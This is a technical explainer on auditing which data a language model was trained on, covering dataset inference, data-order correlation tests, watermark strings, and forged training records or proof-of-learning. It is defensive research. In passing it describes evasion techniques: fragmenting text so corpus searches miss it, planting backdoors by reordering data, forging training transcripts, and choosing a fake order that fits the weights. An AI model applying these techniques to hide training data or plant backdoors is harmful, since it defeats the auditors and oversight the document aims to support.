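A signal too weak to identify one document may be enough for a thousand. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models, asks whether a whole collection was in the training data. It needs a suspect set and a held-out set, which must come from the same distribution but which the model has definitely not trained on. The test then has four steps:

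1. Split each set into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute many membership scores for the A parts, and fit a simple linear model that learns which scores separate the two sets.
3. Use that linear model to give each text in the B parts a single combined score.
4. Apply a t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

This test was tried on Pythia models and the Pile with about 1,000 texts. It gives a p-value, the probability of seeing so large a difference between two sets of text if the model had trained on neither. The p-value was below 0.1 for every part of the Pile in the training data, and above 0.5 for every comparison between two sets of unseen text. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since even an ideal test would raise a false alarm one time in ten at that threshold.

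Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer documents under better conditions. With Ai2's original run as the reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. Reaching the same chance took 14 pairs when the reference was retrained with a different seed, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before that training stage.

These numbers are unreliable if the held-out set is a different kind of text from the documents being tested. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would have made this error look more certain.

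Suitable held-out text is often missing. The Pile has an official validation split, but Das and colleagues point out that Dolma and LAION's datasets don't have one. Shi and colleagues had to leave out two of OLMo 2's sources, scientific papers from arXiv and a collection of mathematical code, because no candidate non-member was different enough from the training data. A developer could solve this with little effort by setting aside a random sample of each source before training and publishing its hashes.

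The text of the held-out sample would have to stay private until after training. Kuditipudi and colleagues note, in the related problem of recognising a copied model, that someone who has the held-out set can train on it and erase the difference. A developer who hadn't used a declared source would have no reason to train on the held-out text, because they need the test to show a difference. They could instead create one by choosing held-out text that is harder to predict than the declared text, so an auditor should select the sample at random.

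Tests can also miss partial use of a dataset. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers, but it exempts developers who trained on fewer than half of the suspect documents. That exemption may be acceptable in a copyright dispute, but an auditor checking a published corpus wants to catch a developer who declared 50,000 medical articles and used only 20,000 of them.

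### Completing a text without having trained on it

Given the first half of a paragraph, a model can write the second half word for word even if the paragraph doesn't count as part of its training data under a common definition of membership, although such output looks like stronger evidence of training than any score. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the definition that counts a text as a member if the training data contain a run of *n* consecutive tokens from it.

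Researchers trained language models from scratch and collected the texts that the models could complete. When they removed those texts from the training data and trained again, the new models could still complete many of them. Some of these texts had near-copies that the filter had left in the training data, and others followed a pattern that a model could continue without having seen the exact text.

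The researchers also produced this result on purpose by fine-tuning models on altered versions of a target text, for example by cutting it into short overlapping pieces surrounded by random tokens. No piece was long enough to count as a match, but the models learned to write out the whole text. A dishonest developer could use the same method to train a model on a text that a search of the corpus for long matching passages would not find.

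Membership scores have the opposite weakness. When Duan and colleagues changed a single random token in texts that Pythia had trained on, the membership inference attacks classified nearly all of them as non-members. A high membership score also doesn't mean a document can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 true members among their 1,000 highest-scoring documents, and none could be extracted with meaningful probability.

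A manifest defines exactly which documents are in a published corpus, because a document's hash is either on the list or not. Testing a model's behaviour can't determine membership that precisely. If the developer listed a news report in the manifest but didn't train on it, the model might still complete the report perfectly after training on ten websites that copied it with small changes.

### What OLMoTrace matches

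OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in April 2025, takes a model's answer and searches the published training data for the same words. It covers data from pretraining and later stages, more than 4 trillion tokens in all, and normally returns results within seconds. It is fast because a sorted index of every position in the corpus lets it look up a phrase of any length without reading all the text.

The software first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur verbatim in the training data. It keeps those with the least common words, because a match for a phrase like "on the other hand" would be uninformative. It then retrieves documents that contain each stretch and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole answer.

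A match shows that the words are in the corpus, but not that the model wrote them because of that document. The same phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, the model could have composed it from more general knowledge, or the influence may have been a text that made the same point in different words. Ai2 warns users against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. To test for influence, someone would have to retrain the model without those documents.

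OLMoTrace also doesn't compare the corpus with the weights. If a developer had published a document but never trained on it, the software would still show it as a match. A long, distinctive quotation with no match could point to undeclared data, but experiments by Liu and colleagues show that a model can also assemble a passage from fragments.

### Declared and undeclared documents

An auditor can learn more about a declared collection from total results than from individual ones. Suppose a corpus includes 50,000 medical articles and the test has the error rates measured by Banaei and colleagues, where 3.8% of members pass and 1% of non-members do.

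| Articles used in training | Articles expected to pass |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1,900 |
| Half | 1,200 |
| None | 500 |

The auditor couldn't say whether any particular article was in the training data, but could easily tell these three cases apart. The calculation assumes that 1% of unseen medical articles pass the threshold. If the auditor had set the threshold with another kind of text, and 3.8% of unseen medical articles passed, an unused collection would also produce 1,900 passes.

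Membership scores may already have exposed one unintentional error in a model's stated training data. Duan and colleagues tested Pythia checkpoints on documents that, according to the published order, each model had just trained on. For most of the models trained on the deduplicated Pile, the AUC rose early in training and then declined. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model it stayed close to chance throughout, and they couldn't explain why. Kuditipudi and colleagues later found that this model had probably trained on the standard Pile instead. If so, the documents tested were not the ones it had just trained on, which would explain the near-chance AUC.

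The same test is of little use for finding undeclared documents. Suppose a developer secretly added 250 web pages to the training data, and an auditor tested 3 billion pages with the same error rates. The test would flag about 10 of the 250, along with 30 million pages that weren't trained on. If the developer had written the pages specially and never put them online, the auditor wouldn't have them to test.

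Reconstructing training data from a model's weights can't yet reliably show whether a given document was used. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model before and after fine-tuning and searched public text for documents that would move the weights in the same direction. For one news-classification task, a model trained on 1,000 of the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. The collection searched contained none of the real data, so the selected documents were useful substitutes. An auditor who used the method on a model with secret training data might likewise find text on the right subject but none of the documents the developer used.

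## Tests that use random data order or planted random strings

Membership inference is hard to trust because nobody knows how a model would treat a document if it had never trained on it. Tests based on deliberate randomness avoid this problem. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and the behaviour of a model with no connection to the training run should not correlate with the shuffled order. If the released model's behaviour does, an auditor can calculate the probability that the correlation arose by chance.

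This probability is a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the shuffle.

Suppose a developer shuffles four documents and trains a model on them in that order. An auditor then finds that the model predicts each document better than the one before it. The shuffle makes all 24 possible orders equally likely, so an unrelated model would rank the documents this way with probability 1/24, or about 0.04. This is true even if some documents are easier to predict than others, so the auditor doesn't need to train a second model without them for comparison.

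### Benchmarks in their published order

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used question order to test whether a model had trained on a benchmark, a set of questions for testing models. Benchmark questions usually have no natural order, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the order in the public file than to other orders was probably trained on that file.

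The simplest version of the test joins the benchmark's questions in their published order and computes the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text. It then does the same for many shuffled versions. If the published order scores higher than each of 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/100. A much smaller p-value would need an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into 50 blocks. They compared each block's score with the average for shuffled versions of that block, then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

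The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The statistical test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data and detected all seven that appeared at least 10 times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. In a second experiment, with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four copies.

The p-value is wrong if the published order isn't random. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, comes in 57 files. For 14 of them, the test flagged models known not to have trained on MMLU, probably because the questions in those files follow some pattern. Oren and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers shuffle the questions before publication and announce that they did.

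An auditor could use this test on a benchmark that is missing from a developer's published corpus. A very small p-value would be evidence of undeclared training data.

### Comparing predictions with the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the order of a whole training run. Their test relies on the fact that models remember recent training data slightly better than older data. They designed it for developers who suspect that someone else's model is a copy of their own, but an auditor with a data-order record can use it on the developer's released weights. It has five steps:

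1. Take a random sample of training sequences from the record, and note when the model received each one.
2. Compute the tested model's average log-probability per token for a short piece of each sequence, such as 64 tokens.
3. Subtract the average log-probability that a reference model gives to the same piece.
4. Measure how closely the resulting scores follow the training order.
5. Calculate how often a random order would give at least as strong a match.

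Here is an invented example with five sequences:

| Position in training | Tested model | Reference model | Difference | Rank of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −2.06 | −0.04 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.42 | −3.40 | −0.02 | 2 |
| 3 | −2.75 | −2.78 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 4 | −3.95 | −3.94 | −0.01 | 3 |
| 5 | −2.48 | −2.55 | 0.07 | 5 |

The test uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For *n* sequences without ties, it is

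*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a sequence's position and its rank. In the example, *d* is 1 for two sequences and 0 for the others, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04.

Without the reference model, the correlation would be −0.3, because differences in how predictable the texts are would hide the small effect of training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried several reference models in a test of the deduplicated Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using 20 million tokens each time:

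| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.001 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The best reference was a model of the same size that EleutherAI had trained on similar text in a different order. A poor reference weakens the test but doesn't cause false positives, as long as the reference model is independent of the order being tested.

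### Results for Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested five model families, each with its own training data: the standard and deduplicated Pythia models, OLMo, OLMo 1.7 and OLMo 2. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, too small to reveal anything about a single document, but such correlations can be statistically significant in a large sample. For a correlation of 0.01, the p-value is about 0.16 with 10,000 sequences and about 10⁻²³ with a million. Scoring a million 64-token sequences with a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 75 minutes on one A100 GPU.

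The traces usually survive further training. The researchers tested more than 40 models that other developers or the original laboratories had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. The abstract reports p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six, although the detailed results show seven exceptions. Four of the seven were fine-tuned from 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models, the smallest Pythia size in the main comparison. Three of those four had also become much worse at predicting the original training data, so hiding a model's origin by fine-tuning may damage the model.

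As expected, neither Pythia order correlated significantly with models from other training runs, including OLMo, Llama 3 and a Pythia model labelled as using a different random seed. Comparing models by their answers is less reliable. On text from the Pile, the standard and deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models gave more similar answers than the standard model and one of its fine-tuned versions. An earlier test based on such similarities would have wrongly indicated that either the standard or the deduplicated model was derived from the other, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

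*Pythia*, EleutherAI's own paper, found no strong link between a sequence's position in training and whether the model could reproduce it exactly. This is compatible with the results above, because exact reproduction is a much cruder measure than a small change in probability averaged over many thousands of sequences.

### The mislabelled Pythia model

This test exposed the mislabelled Pythia model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, whose predictions followed the order of the standard Pile. An older version, with "v0" in its name, matched its label. The table gives the p-value for each model against each order.

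| Model | Standard Pile order | Deduplicated Pile order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | 0.96 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| **pythia-2.8b-deduped** | **1 × 10⁻⁶⁰** | **0.91** |
| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

Even the result of 10⁻⁶⁰ corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 in a sample of 100,000 sequences.

A later experiment, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, trained one copy of the model on each version of the Pile, starting from the published checkpoint for update 0, and compared the results with EleutherAI's later checkpoints. The main measure was the distance between two sets of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them.

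The copy trained on the standard Pile was closer to the published weights in every set-up tried with both datasets. In the best set-up, its distance was 2.36, compared with 2.63 for the copy trained on the deduplicated Pile. As a control, the author repeated the experiment with pythia-70m-deduped, whose label nobody had questioned. This time the copy trained on the deduplicated Pile was closer, with a distance of 113 against 122 after 1,000 updates.

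The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence". The gap between the datasets was small compared with the effect of the hardware. EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs. The author had at most 16, so he or she added up the contributions to each update in a different order, which changes the rounding. Moving from 8 GPUs to 16, with other adjustments, reduced the distance for the standard Pile from 3.75 to 2.36.

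The distance can also depend on how the data are shuffled. In a test with the 70-million-parameter model, the copy trained on EleutherAI's pre-shuffled deduplicated data was 3.89 away from the published weights after 128 updates. A different shuffle of the deduplicated Pile gave 5.14, slightly more than the 5.06 for the standard Pile, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean the corpus is wrong. The retraining supports the earlier finding, but the correlation test is much stronger evidence.

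The model labelled as standard, pythia-2.8b, also had a problem. Its main weights file was almost the same as the final deduplicated model's, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, whereas the two separately trained v0 models had a similarity of only about 0.43. EleutherAI may have trained one model on the standard Pile and uploaded nearly the same weights under both names, or it may have trained the "deduplicated" model on the wrong files. The tests can't distinguish these explanations.

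EleutherAI doesn't appear to have corrected the label on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The model's page, *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023), lists the deduplicated Pile as the training data, and in June 2026 it still held the weights file that EleutherAI uploaded in April 2023. The retraining author says EleutherAI is fixing the corrupt files but doesn't mention changing the label. EleutherAI replaced pythia-14m, which had a similar mix-up, and posted an apology, but no such notice is widely known for pythia-2.8b-deduped.

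### Extra data, later changes and false orders

A very small p-value links the weights to a particular training order, but it links them to a particular run only if no other run used that order. EleutherAI used the same batch order for all Pythia models trained on the same version of the Pile, so the test couldn't reveal a mix-up between two of those runs.

The test is also poor at finding undeclared data. If a developer followed the published order but added 250 poisoned documents, the declared sequences would still be in the right order relative to each other, and the correlation would hardly change. A developer could also pass after starting from another model's finished weights, or after training on secret data once the declared run ended. Many fine-tuned models passed the test easily, so a pass doesn't rule out later changes to the weights.

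An auditor can more easily detect declared data that the developer never used, because the test can be run on one part of the corpus. Suppose a developer declares 50,000 medical articles. If training on them normally produced a correlation of 0.05, a sample with one sequence from each article would give a p-value of around 10⁻²⁹. With a correlation of 0.01, the p-value would be only about 0.01, so failing to detect the articles would be much weaker evidence that the developer left them out. The auditor could estimate the expected correlation from similar articles elsewhere in the corpus.

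A developer who publishes a made-up order will normally fail the test, because the weights won't reflect it. But the developer could measure how well the finished model predicts each document, then publish an order that puts the best-predicted documents last. This order would pass the test even if the model had never trained on any of the documents. The p-value is valid only if the order was random and nobody chose it to fit the weights.

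One defence is to sign and log the data-order record before training. Another is to require that the order come from a standard shuffling program and a short seed. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion orders. A developer who tried them all on an unrelated model could expect a best p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, far larger than 10⁻⁶⁰. The seed limit works only if the developer has already fixed the corpus, its file order and the shuffling program, since changing any of them would give the developer more orders to try.

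Even an honestly reported data order can mislead if it isn't fully random. Many developers save their best text for the last stage of training, and an unrelated model might also predict that text more easily. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore apply the test within a single shuffled stage. They also suggest that a developer who can't publish the whole corpus could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders could then check whether the weights came from that training run, but they couldn't verify the undisclosed data.

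### Strings planted by data owners

Writers and publishers can plant a random string in their documents before putting them online. To test a model later, the owner compares the model's loss on the planted string with its loss on other strings generated in the same way. If the planted string has a lower loss than each of 999 alternatives, the p-value is 1/1,000. As with tests of data order, the owner doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

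The owner must be able to prove which string they planted and that they chose it at random. Otherwise they could test thousands of strings on the finished model and claim to have planted the one with the lowest loss. Publishing a hash of the string and the method for generating the alternatives before the model's release would prevent this.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California proposed two such "data watermarks". One adds a sequence of random characters to each document. The other replaces some letters with characters that look the same but have different Unicode numbers, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", so readers are unlikely to notice. Longer watermarks and more copies made detection easier. A larger training dataset made it harder, unless the model was larger too.

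To test the idea on a real model, the researchers looked for hashes that happened to occur in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. A hash looks like a random string, so it can serve as a natural watermark. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

Smaller models may need many more copies. Also in 2024, a team led by researchers at Imperial College London tested "copyright traps", which are made-up passages hidden in a book, by adding them to books in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Existing methods could not detect medium-length traps repeated 100 times. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detectable with an AUC of 0.75, which is too low to identify an individual trap with confidence. Oren and colleagues needed only about four copies of a benchmark, but each copy contained hundreds of questions whose signals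 they could combine.

Given these numbers, someone with only a few web pages can't use planted strings effectively. A publisher with thousands of articles could repeat a string often enough, but repetition makes the string easier to remove. Deduplication software may delete passages that occur in many documents, and quality filters may reject text that looks like gibberish. A developer who knows about the string can search for it and delete it. Failing to detect a planted string is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use the documents.

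When the corpus is published, planted strings can reveal undeclared training data. If the weights show clear signs of a string that is nowhere in the corpus, the developer must have trained on other data or started from a model that was. This holds whether the string came from the owner's website or from a copy on another site. The auditor should search the original text as well as the token files, in case a later processing step altered the string.

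A planted string that is in the published corpus provides weaker evidence. Finding it in the weights shows that the model trained on the string, but doesn't show whether it trained on the rest of the document. A dishonest developer could list 50,000 medical articles in the corpus and train only on the strings planted in them.

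## Whether other data could account for the same weights

Even if an outsider repeats every update in a developer's complete training transcript and arrives at the next checkpoint each time, the developer may have trained on different data that produces the same checkpoints and written the transcript afterwards. Choi and colleagues therefore require uniqueness, meaning that the developer must be unable, even with a lot of time, to find a second dataset that honestly leads to the same weights under the agreed training rules. Without such rules, the developer can easily write a false account by declaring the finished weights to be the random starting point.

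### A model with one weight

The smallest possible model has one weight, *w*, and predicts *y* as *wx*. If the loss is (*wx* − *y*)², its gradient (the slope of the loss as *w* changes) is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*). Each update multiplies the gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from *w*.

| Current weight | Gradient for *x* = 1, *y* = 3 | Gradient for *x* = 3, *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 |
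| 0.1 | −5.8 | −4.2 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, both examples move the weight from 0 to 0.6, so no one can tell from a record of that step which one the developer used. If the weight starts at 0.1 instead, they move it to 0.68 and 0.52. The two examples are interchangeable only when the weight is exactly 0, so a forger must know the current weights before choosing the replacement, as a developer who kept the checkpoints would.

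### Steering a model by reordering its data

The order of the examples affects the final weight even when the data are genuine. Starting from a weight of 0, training on (1, 3) and then (3, 1) changes the weight to 0.6 and then to 0.12. The opposite order changes it to 0.6 and then to 1.08.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used this effect to damage models without altering any training example. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a model on small random batches of data.) Rearranging whole batches lowered the test accuracy of an image classifier with about 11 million weights from 90.5% to about 78%, but did not harm a classifier of news articles. Moving individual examples between batches reduced the image classifier to random guessing after the first pass through the data, and lowered the news classifier's accuracy from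 90.9% to as low as 56.5%.

They also planted backdoors using only genuine images. The attacker calculated the update that a poisoned batch would cause, then searched random batches of genuine images for one with a similar update. The trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 68% when not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning.

A developer could therefore publish a clean corpus and an accurate data order and still have planted a backdoor by choosing that order. The accuracy experiments made 50 to 200 passes over small datasets, so they don't show how well such attacks would work in pretraining, where a model sees most documents once or a few times.

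### Forged training records

A developer can also keep the same weights and change the training record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, consider a developer who has to remove someone's data from a model but doesn't want to retrain it. For each batch that contained the data, the developer draws many random batches from the remaining examples, calculates the update each would cause, and records the batch whose update lands closest to the next checkpoint.

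One test of this forgery used LeNet-5, a network with about 62,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 1,000 images per batch, the distance between the forged weights and the true checkpoint's weights was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ when the replacements came from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

Large batches make forgery easier because the averages of large random samples are all close to the same mean. If *σ*² is the total variance of the updates from single examples and *b* is the batch size, the probability that a batch's update is more than *ε* from the mean is at most

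*σ*² / (*bε*²)

Thudi and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, a forger can meet any tolerance above zero. But to keep the same guarantee with a tolerance 100 times smaller, the forger needs batches 10,000 times larger.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a developer accused of training on a particular picture could dispute a membership inference result by forging a training record that omits the picture. For image models with 61,700 to 5.75 million weights, the researchers forged records they considered valid for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits and 87.8% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They counted a record as valid if it led to weights close to the originals and membership tests gave the same answers for both sets of weights. They did not require the differences in weights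 to be small enough to pass for rounding errors.

Unusual examples are harder to replace. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier trained on one example per batch. If all the other examples lie on a flat surface and the disputed one lies off it, none of the others can produce the same gradient.

### Forgeries and rounding errors

A tester can't always demand a perfect match, because an honest repetition of the training may round numbers differently. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the differences between honest repetitions for four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, then compared them with the errors left by published forging methods.

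| Number format | Largest honest error | Forgery error, whole batch replaced | Forgery error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | About 10⁻⁶ | At least 10,000 times larger | About 10 to 100,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (float16) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 10,000 times larger | About 10 to 100,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times larger | Similar, or about 10 times larger |

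A tester who knows the normal rounding error would therefore catch most of these forgeries. The hardest to catch is a single replaced example in bfloat16, which developers often use for large language models because it saves memory and time. This case is also the closest to hiding one document in a large batch.

Setting the tolerance is difficult without the developer's hardware. With the software's automatic speed tuning turned off, the researchers got identical results when they repeated a LeNet-5 training step on the same type of chip, but differences of about 10⁻⁶ on another type. A tester who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer who had used different chips. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ might accept the best forgeries by Thudi and colleagues, although Suliman and colleagues got larger errors with the same method.

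They also found that examples the model already predicted well were easier to replace, because such examples barely change the weights. Documents that the model predicts badly, such as the first copies of a poisoned text, should be harder to hide.

### Finding an exact match

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a particular update. A tester can check these conditions efficiently on a real checkpoint, and every checkpoint the researchers sampled met them. According to Suliman and colleagues, this analysis covers existing forging methods, which take replacement examples from the developer's own dataset, but not examples made specially for forging.

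Adding a constant *c* to the one-weight model shows why a single example is hard to forge. The model then predicts *wx* + *c*, and the gradient for *c* is 2(*wx* + *c* − *y*). Dividing the gradient for *w* by the gradient for *c* gives *x*, and *y* can then be calculated. When *w* and *c* are both 0, the example (1, 3) gives gradients of −6 for *w* and −6 for *c*, while (3, 1) gives −6 and −2. Suliman and colleagues prove that two different examples can never give the same gradient in a standard fully connected classifier.

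Averaging over a batch brings the ambiguity back. At the same weights, the batch (1, 3), (3, 1) and the batch (1, 2), (2, 2) both give average gradients of −6 and −4, although they have no example in common. For larger networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many matching batches exist if

*db* > *d*₁(*d* + *b*)

where *d* is the number of inputs, *b* the batch size and *d*₁ the width of the first hidden layer. For 32 digit images of 784 pixels and a layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. The condition can never hold if the layer is at least as wide as the input, although matching batches might still exist. The forged images may also need impossible pixel values. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid match isn't computationally feasible.

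Text is even more restricted, because every token must come from a fixed vocabulary. A batch from the main phase of Open-1B's training has 4.7 million tokens and fits in about 10 megabytes, while its gradient consists of 1.61 billion numbers. There are far more possible gradients than batches, so two different batches are very unlikely to produce the same gradient by accident. This rough count doesn't prove that no other data would match, and some matching data is easy to construct. For instance, Ai2's software masks highly repetitive sequences, so swapping one masked sequence for another should leave the weights unchanged.

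Two papers from September 2025 develop the theory further. *The Measure of Deception* bounds how much of the space of possible examples a forger could use, including when the forger replaces a whole batch. It treats data as points in a continuous space, so its results don't carry over directly to tokens. *zkUnlearner*, a system for proving that a developer has removed data from a model, also counts replacement batches of a different size as forgeries. A transcript with a fixed batch size would rule those out.

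None of these studies forged a record for a large language model. The largest model in the forging experiments had about 5.75 million weights, and Open-1B has 280 times as many.

### A seed computed from the documents

Choi and colleagues propose a rule that would make forgery much harder even if the tester has to allow for rounding errors. The developer must compute the random seed from the data:

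*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *s*rand)

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the documents in an agreed initial order, *H* is a cryptographic hash function, and ∘ means placing values end to end. The developer chooses *s*rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and the data order. A tester needs only the document hashes and *s*rand to recompute the seed.

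Changing one bit of one document changes its hash, which changes the input to the outer hash and gives an unrelated seed. For example, suppose three documents have the hashes 12, 57 and 83. The toy rule used earlier for Merkle trees, which keeps the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*, combines 12 and 57 into 35, then 35 and 83 into 86. With 86 as the seed, the earlier toy shuffle orders 12 sequences starting with 8, 3, 11, 6. If an edit changes the last hash from 83 to 84, the seed becomes 93 and the order starts with 2, 4, 6, 8.

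A forger must choose replacement data to suit the starting weight, but changing the data can change that weight. In the one-weight model, replacing (1, 3) with (3, 1) works only if the weight is 0. The replacement changes the seed, which might move the starting weight to 0.1, where the two examples give different gradients. Choosing another example to suit 0.1 changes the seed again. Choi and colleagues know of no way to make data that produces a chosen gradient at every weight a forger might encounter.

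The security argument assumes that the hash function behaves like a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives an independent random answer to every new input. Under that assumption, trial and error is the only way to find two datasets with similar orders. If a forger needed ten documents to land in ten particular batches out of Open-1B's 80,957, a random order would succeed about once in 10⁴⁹ attempts. No real hash function is a random oracle, and Choi and colleagues leave finding a more realistic assumption to future work.

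The rule also limits data-ordering attacks. A developer can still choose among random orders by trying different values of *s*rand, or by adding a stray space to a document to get more seeds, but can't design an order.

### Cases the seed doesn't cover

The seed can't guarantee uniqueness if training always ends in the same place. In the one-weight model, long enough training on either (1, 2) or (3, 6) leads to *w* = 2 from any starting weight, given a suitable learning rate. Both transcripts would be accurate and follow the rule. Choi and colleagues argue informally that large neural networks are different. The units in a layer can swap places without changing the model's output, so a layer with *n* units has *n*! equivalent arrangements, and different starting weights usually lead to different ones. Their argument depends on these arrangements being far apart, and they leave open when that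 is true.

The developer also has to finalize the dataset before training on it. A run with several stages can use a new seed for each stage, as long as each dataset is too large for someone to try all its possible orders. Reinforcement learning can't meet the requirement to finalize the data first because the model generates some of it during the run.

Skipping batches by hand would give the developer some control over the order again, which an automatic rule avoids. Donaghy and colleagues report that Open-1B's software skipped five updates whenever the gradient's size exceeded a set limit, which happened twice.

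A developer could train on undeclared data and still pass a check of the seed. They could prepare a public corpus and a secret one, compute a correct seed for the public corpus, and alternate between batches from the two. The starting weights and the declared order would both match the seed. Choi and colleagues treat this as data addition, which a tester has to detect by examining the checkpoints.

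### The seeds of released models

No released language model is widely known to use a seed computed from its documents. The seeds for PolyPythias, OLMo 2 1B and Open-1B were simply chosen numbers, 42 in Open-1B's case. Open-1B's software combined its seed with source names, which don't depend on the documents' contents, so replacing a document with another of the same length in tokens would leave every other document in place.

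Open-1B relies on exact matching instead, so a forged batch would have to reproduce the published results to the last bit. Comparing the weights alone might not expose a forgery, because Gensyn stored them in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and slightly different updates can round to the same weights. Gensyn also hashed the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which it kept in 32-bit precision, preserving much smaller differences.

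With little extra work, Gensyn could have added the protection Choi and colleagues proposed by hashing the documents before training and using the resulting seed instead of 42.

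## Checking a training transcript by sampling

A seed computed from the documents doesn't stop a developer from making up checkpoints. An auditor could expose fake checkpoints by repeating the whole training run, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. They propose repeating a few stretches of the training and checking the rest with tests that need less computing power.

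### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

The method began as a way to settle who owns a stolen model. A thief has the finished weights but not the history of the run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the owner save the weights every *k* updates, along with the settings, the list of examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. An auditor then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next *k* updates and measures how far the result is from the next saved checkpoint. To save work, the auditor repeats only the few largest changes in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected a forged record to contain an unusually big jump.

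Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they had done it with much less computation. In one of their methods, the forger places invented checkpoints on a straight line between a chosen starting point and the stolen weights, so close together that each step is smaller than the error the auditor allows. The forger then adjusts the training examples until training on them barely changes the weights.

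Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, both of which the auditor can refuse. But the group, which included all seven people who wrote the original proposal, also built forgeries that needed less computation and worked under many settings. A forger who knows that the auditor checks only the largest changes can steer the checks towards harmless updates, for example by making a few genuine updates larger than all the invented ones. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

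Small gaps between checkpoints don't show that a training record is honest either, although one later scheme assumed that forged records have larger gaps than honest ones. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes a forged record for an image classifier in which the largest gap was 0.019, compared with 0.021 in the honest record.

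### Proof of training data

Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who spend less than the original training run cost, because a thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training a new model. But a developer who wants to hide 250 poisoned documents might pay for a second training run to cover them up. Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data, that requires stopping every forger whose computation is feasible.

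Their definition covers two cases:

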